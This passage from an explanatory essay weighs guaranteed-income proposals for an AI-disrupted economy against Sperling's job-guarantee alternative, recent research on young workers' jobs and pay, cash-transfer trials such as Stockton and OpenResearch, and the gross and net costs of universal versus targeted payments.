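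Altman's proposed share of computing power is further from what she wants. Its value would depend on the market price that month, so people couldn't count on it as she thinks they should be able to, and they would have to sell it before they could pay the rent. OpenAI's April proposals are closer to Chao's, with similar ideas on tax and working hours. The biggest difference is that Chao also wants to limit the power of the companies that control AI's infrastructure.

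### Is money enough?

Alondra Nelson, a scholar who helped draft the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told The New Republic that AI developers talk about work as if it were only a burden. She said that work is also how people form communities and identities, and that money does not replace that.

Nelson's objection applies fully to Besiroglu and Musk, who imagine life without jobs, but less to Foster, who lists good work among her guarantees. At the Aspen talk she said such a job might end at three o'clock so a parent can collect a child from school. People would also keep their guaranteed income when they took a job, so it would not penalise them for working.

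But Foster is vague about where the good jobs would come from. When the moderator, Maureen Conway, asked how a guarantee of good work might work in practice, Foster mostly talked about cash again, saying that families with more money have the time and resources to look for better jobs. That is plausible when employers are hiring. But if AI reduces the number of jobs, someone has to create new ones, and Foster did not say who would do that.

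Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, has a more developed answer. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, an essay in the journal Democracy, he proposes using AI's gains to fund millions of "double dignity jobs", which pay decently and provide care or opportunity to someone else. He points to shortages in American schools, where eight million pupils attend schools without a counsellor and there is one psychologist for every 1,127 pupils. Like Foster, he expects people will still want human carers and teachers.

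He objects to UBI partly because it pays everyone the same regardless of need. He estimates that Yang's plan would cost over $3 trillion a year and one of Altman's about $3.6 trillion. For roughly $1 trillion less than such plans, he says, government could fund or subsidise 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, as well as child allowances, wage bonuses and help for workers who have to change jobs. The comparison is less damaging to Foster because she accepts starting with parents or people under an income limit. Still, money spent on monthly cheques can't also pay for school counsellors, and she lists seven guarantees without ranking them.

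In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) makes full employment the goal, arguing that it is vital to wage growth and workers' power. He also argues that Silicon Valley offered UBI as a way to live with joblessness rather than reduce it. Cash may also give workers power, as Foster and Warren argued in 2023, but threatening to quit is much less effective when many other people want the job.

Foster draws on Franklin Roosevelt's economic bill of rights, while Sperling points out that a decade earlier Roosevelt chose public jobs over cheaper cash relief because he thought Americans wanted to work and contribute. Even the economic bill of rights listed the right to a job first, so Roosevelt's views support Sperling more than Foster on this point.

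Foster could add Sperling's jobs to her guarantee of good work without giving up cash payments. She could also fairly reply that cash can arrive the next month, while training a laid-off accountant to support disabled adults takes time, and not every accountant would want the work or be good at it.

Foster and Sperling disagree mainly about whether an economic floor should have conditions. Sperling wants one for anyone engaged in work or another "economic contribution", which he defines broadly enough to include much unpaid care. He dislikes punitive work requirements that make people repeatedly fill out forms to keep their health cover, but his floor would still need some way of deciding who is contributing. Foster's would not, and she told the Aspen audience that work requirements are "designed to hold people back".

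## Does the evidence on jobs, cash and cost support her?

Foster's 2025 prediction of deep economic uncertainty is now easier to check, because economists have more than three years of data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They have found fewer openings for young people in some white-collar jobs, and some signs of lower pay, but no wave of job losses.

### Young workers and starting pay

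The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. It ranks occupations by how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks, with software developers near the top and nursing aides near the bottom. By September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 per cent relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers held up. The estimate controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a rise in interest rates, so trouble at particular tech companies can't explain the fall.

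The August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) uses a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). On the same measure, the gap had widened from 15 per cent a year earlier.

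Employers have mostly done this by hiring fewer young people rather than firing more of them. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and accounting for that shrinks the difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample of firms, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. Something else may be hurting young graduates, or AI may be hurting them because it does the kind of work that degrees prepare people for. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

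Pay may be falling as well. *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) uses a database built from online professional profiles to score firms' exposure to AI by the jobs their staff held just before ChatGPT's release. After the release, starting pay at the more exposed firms fell by 4.5 per cent relative to starting pay at the least exposed fifth. Junior pay fell by 6.3 per cent, while senior pay held steady or rose. These results call for caution because many of the wages are estimates from a statistical model.

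In the August 2026 revision of *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) added official wage data for knowledge-heavy industries. They found that by 2025, median pay in occupations near the top of the exposure scale had fallen by 4.9 per cent relative to those near the bottom, with no detectable change in employment. The rate at which people in exposed jobs moved to new employers also fell by more than a quarter.

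Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find fewer jobs for the young and little change in base pay, whereas Azar and his co-authors find lower pay and no detectable loss of jobs. The results may differ partly because Azar's employment figures cover all ages, which could hide a fall among the youngest. Starting pay also changes sooner than the salaries of existing employees.

### Evidence on the other side

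*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that employment rose by about 4 per cent between 2019 and 2024 in the 38 occupations where AI was most applicable. It fell slightly over the same period in the 35 where AI was least applicable. But the pandemic hit manual jobs hard in those years, and the data stop in 2024, when employment in the first group had just begun to dip. The paper therefore can't rule out the damage that the payroll study found among young workers.

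It is more useful as a check on old forecasts. In 2017 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that roughly 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In the high-risk occupations that Broady and colleagues could check, employment fell by an average of only 3 per cent. It halved for telemarketers but more than doubled for fashion models. A forecast can be right about which tasks a machine could do and still poorly predict how many people will have work.

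Evidence from autumn 2026 on whether AI is reducing employment is mixed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines June, July and August, when graduates flood the job market and any harm to them from AI should be greatest. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching did not change the result. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment. However, Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported in November that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

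These findings can all be true. A graduate who doesn't get a programming job and works in a shop instead is still employed, so the change appears in payroll data for programmers but not in unemployment figures.

In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a brief for Equitable Growth, Beech (2026) concludes that federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labour market. The monthly household survey gives only a rough picture of particular occupations, and the records that follow workers from one employer to the next don't include their occupations. Surveys of whether firms use AI often ask for a yes or no, and nobody can link the answers to what happened to the firms' staff. Unemployment insurance claims leave out independent contractors, whose insecurity first drew Foster to this subject.

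This evidence fits Foster's prediction of uncertainty better than it fits forecasts of a world without jobs. It also strengthens her case for a payment that doesn't depend on losing a job. If the main harm so far is that employers don't hire young people, unemployment insurance and cash after a layoff would both fail to reach many of them.

A monthly cheque also makes up for a pay cut better than for a lost job. A worker on $3,500 a month who took a 4.9 per cent pay cut would lose about $170, and $500 a month would cover that almost three times over. But many people in exposed occupations earn decent salaries, and a scheme with a low income limit would exclude them.

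The evidence is weaker for her claim that cash gives workers bargaining power, since Azar and colleagues suspect that people in exposed jobs move less because they have fewer offers.

### What happened when people got cash

Foster cites Stockton's trial more than any other, and her organisation helped to pay for it. From February 2019, 125 residents received $500 a month for two years, while a comparison group of 200 did not. Stacia West, Amy Castro Baker and colleagues reported in *Preliminary Analysis: SEED's First Year* (2021) that the share of recipients in full-time work rose from 28 to 40 per cent in the first year, while the comparison group's share rose from 32 to 37 per cent.

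The cash did not lead large numbers of people to give up work. But the recipients' advantage was seven percentage points, or about nine people in a group of 125, which is too few to support the stronger claim that cash puts people into work.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran a much larger trial in Texas and Illinois. It paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and paid a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, reports that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the workforce than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. This offset about an eighth of the $12,000 a year they received, so they were still well ahead.

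The trial also found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs. This counts against Foster's claim to her Aspen audience that families with more money have the time to look for better work. Recipients got $36,000 over three years, which should have been enough to produce some improvement.

Whether working less is a failure depends on what the payments are meant to achieve. The Economic Security Project describes a pilot in Shreveport, Louisiana, that produced no lasting rise in household income, but in which parents cut overtime and second jobs to spend more time with their children. That is both human flourishing, as Foster would see it, and lost tax revenue, as a finance ministry would.

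The group's August 2026 review argues that cash does most good at moments of transition, and its best examples are striking:

| Who received cash | What the review reports |
|---|---|
| Families getting rental help in Philadelphia | Half as likely to become homeless as families without the cash |
| Young parents in Baltimore | More than twice the rate of applications to education or training |
| People leaving prison | 41 per cent fewer parole violations |
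| Young people leaving foster care in New York City | Homelessness down from 13 per cent to 1 per cent within a year |

The review comes from an organisation that exists to promote these payments, and its staff chose the examples. With more than 250 pilots, each measuring many outcomes, some would show large effects by chance. The New York figure compares young people before and after the payments, so it includes some who would have found housing anyway. The staff argue that judging cash by broad, long-run averages hides its benefits. They may be right, but supporters of a policy with disappointing average effects would say the same. To their credit, they include weak results, such as a pilot in Oakland that did not build long-term savings, though it did cushion families when pandemic aid ended.

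Conservative critics draw the opposite lesson from research on cash. In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, Corinth (2026) warns that payments would weaken the incentive to work and hold back upward mobility. Corinth, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, wrote the National Review article with Joshua Bandoch of the Competitive Enterprise Institute. They want the new Democratic Congress to reject UBI, and they prefer work incentives, training and apprenticeships. The OpenResearch result supports their view that payments reduce work, but the fall of 1.3 hours a week is small. Apprenticeships also depend on employers taking on beginners, which they seem to be doing less in exposed occupations.

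### From a trial to a nation

Neither side can use these trials to predict the effects of a permanent national payment. People who know the money will stop in three years have good reason to keep their jobs. With a lifetime guarantee, more of them might quit, or more might risk retraining or starting a business.

A national scheme could also have effects that the Stockton trial was too small to produce. Giving 125 people an extra $500 doesn't change rents in Stockton, but giving it to everyone in the country might. Employers might have to pay more to attract staff, or might be able to pay less because the government was topping up wages. Nobody's taxes went up to pay for the trial, whereas many people in a national scheme would receive both a cheque and a larger tax bill.

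The first year of the Stockton trial was a good time to look for work. The pandemic arrived in the second, so that year is the closest available test of cash payments during mass job loss. In their later analysis, West and Castro found that the benefits to recipients' health and finances were clearer before the pandemic than during it. The test is imperfect because the comparison group was by then receiving federal stimulus cheques and most people expected their jobs to come back. If AI removed jobs permanently, people would live on the payment for years, which has not been tested in any American trial.

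### Hanauer's three trillion dollars

On Pitchfork Economics, Hanauer calculated that giving 300 million people $10,000 a year would cost $3 trillion. He thought the richest 1 per cent earned only a couple of trillion in total, so even taking all their income would not cover it. The payment would also come to just $833 a month, which is less than a quarter of a $3,500 monthly wage and too little for most people who lost a job to live on.

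The $3 trillion is a gross cost, the total the government pays out. Much of the money would go to people who would pay it back in higher taxes. Suppose a flat tax of 20 per cent on $15 trillion of income paid for the scheme. A single person earning $20,000 would pay $4,000 in new tax and come out $6,000 ahead. Someone on $50,000 would break even, and someone on $100,000 would lose $10,000. The net cost is the amount transferred from people who lose money to people who gain it, which is far less than $3 trillion.

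Karl Widerquist worked this out for a somewhat different scheme in *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017). He assumed $12,000 for each adult and $6,000 for each child, and estimated a gross cost of about $3.4 trillion but a net cost of $539 billion. The net figure assumes that the government would take back half of each extra dollar that people on low incomes earned, which would give them less reason to work more hours, the problem Corinth raises. Despite the lower net cost, politicians would also first have to persuade Congress to raise trillions in tax.

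Foster says the cheque should keep coming after a promotion. That is still possible under this arithmetic if the tax system takes the money back from high earners. After taxes, a universal payment can leave everyone with the same money as a targeted one.

Targeting cuts the gross cost more directly, as a few sums show:

| Who gets the money | Payment | Gross cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million people | $10,000 a year | $3 trillion |
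| 300 million people | $500 a month | $1.8 trillion |
| The poorest 100 million | $500 a month | $600 billion |
| The 21 million workers laid off or fired each year | $500 a month for six months | $63 billion |

Hanauer estimated the cost of the child tax credit at about $125 billion a year. Cash after a layoff would cost half as much as the credit, and a universal payment of $10,000 would cost 24 times as much as the credit. Foster uses "guaranteed income" for all of these schemes, so she can't defend or reject the cost until she picks one.

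### Is the debt a choice?

Foster didn't dispute Hanauer's sum. She told Pitchfork Economics that "the debt is a choice we're making" and pointed to the tax cuts from Donald Trump's first term, which she expected to expire the following year.

Most of the 2017 tax cuts for individuals did not expire, because Trump signed a law in July 2025 that made them permanent. The low corporate tax rate, which Foster singled out, was already permanent, so Congress would have had to vote to raise it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the whole law, including its spending cuts, would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The law also raised the ordinary child tax credit to $2,200 a child but did not bring back the monthly cheques.

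That supports Foster's point that deficits reflect political choices. Spread over ten years, $3.4 trillion is $340 billion a year, which on Hanauer's figure would pay for the expanded child tax credit more than twice over. But it is about a ninth of the cost of giving everyone $10,000. Her answer therefore holds for the targeted programmes she accepts, but not for the universal one Hanauer was asking about.

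AI could make a guaranteed income harder to fund. If it moves income from wages to profits, taxes on wages will bring in less as more people need help, and the government would have to raise more from companies and their owners.

Foster also replied that cash is an investment, because it helps children do better at school and adults start businesses. Hanauer's co-host added that debt matters only relative to the size of the economy, so growth can make it affordable, and Hanauer largely agreed. None of them estimated the return. The argument is strongest for children, who have decades to earn more and pay more tax. It is weaker for adults, because OpenResearch's recipients earned slightly less. Foster conceded that a sensible government would introduce her guarantees in a responsible order.

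Corinth's warning about inflation also depends on how the government funds the cheques. If taxes pay for them, some people spend more and others less, although prices could still rise for things that poorer households buy. If the government borrows the money, total spending rises, and so does the risk of inflation.

Hanauer also fears that anger at people who stop working would destroy support for the payment. His co-host told him there was a difference between "non-zero and 20%", and Hanauer answered that the number was "not 1%". The OpenResearch estimate of 2 percentage points suggests that both were right, at least for a payment that lasts three years. But a small average may not reassure voters who know a neighbour who quit. Resentment might fade if AI put many people out of work through no fault of their own, or it might grow because those still working would be paying for more people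 who weren't.
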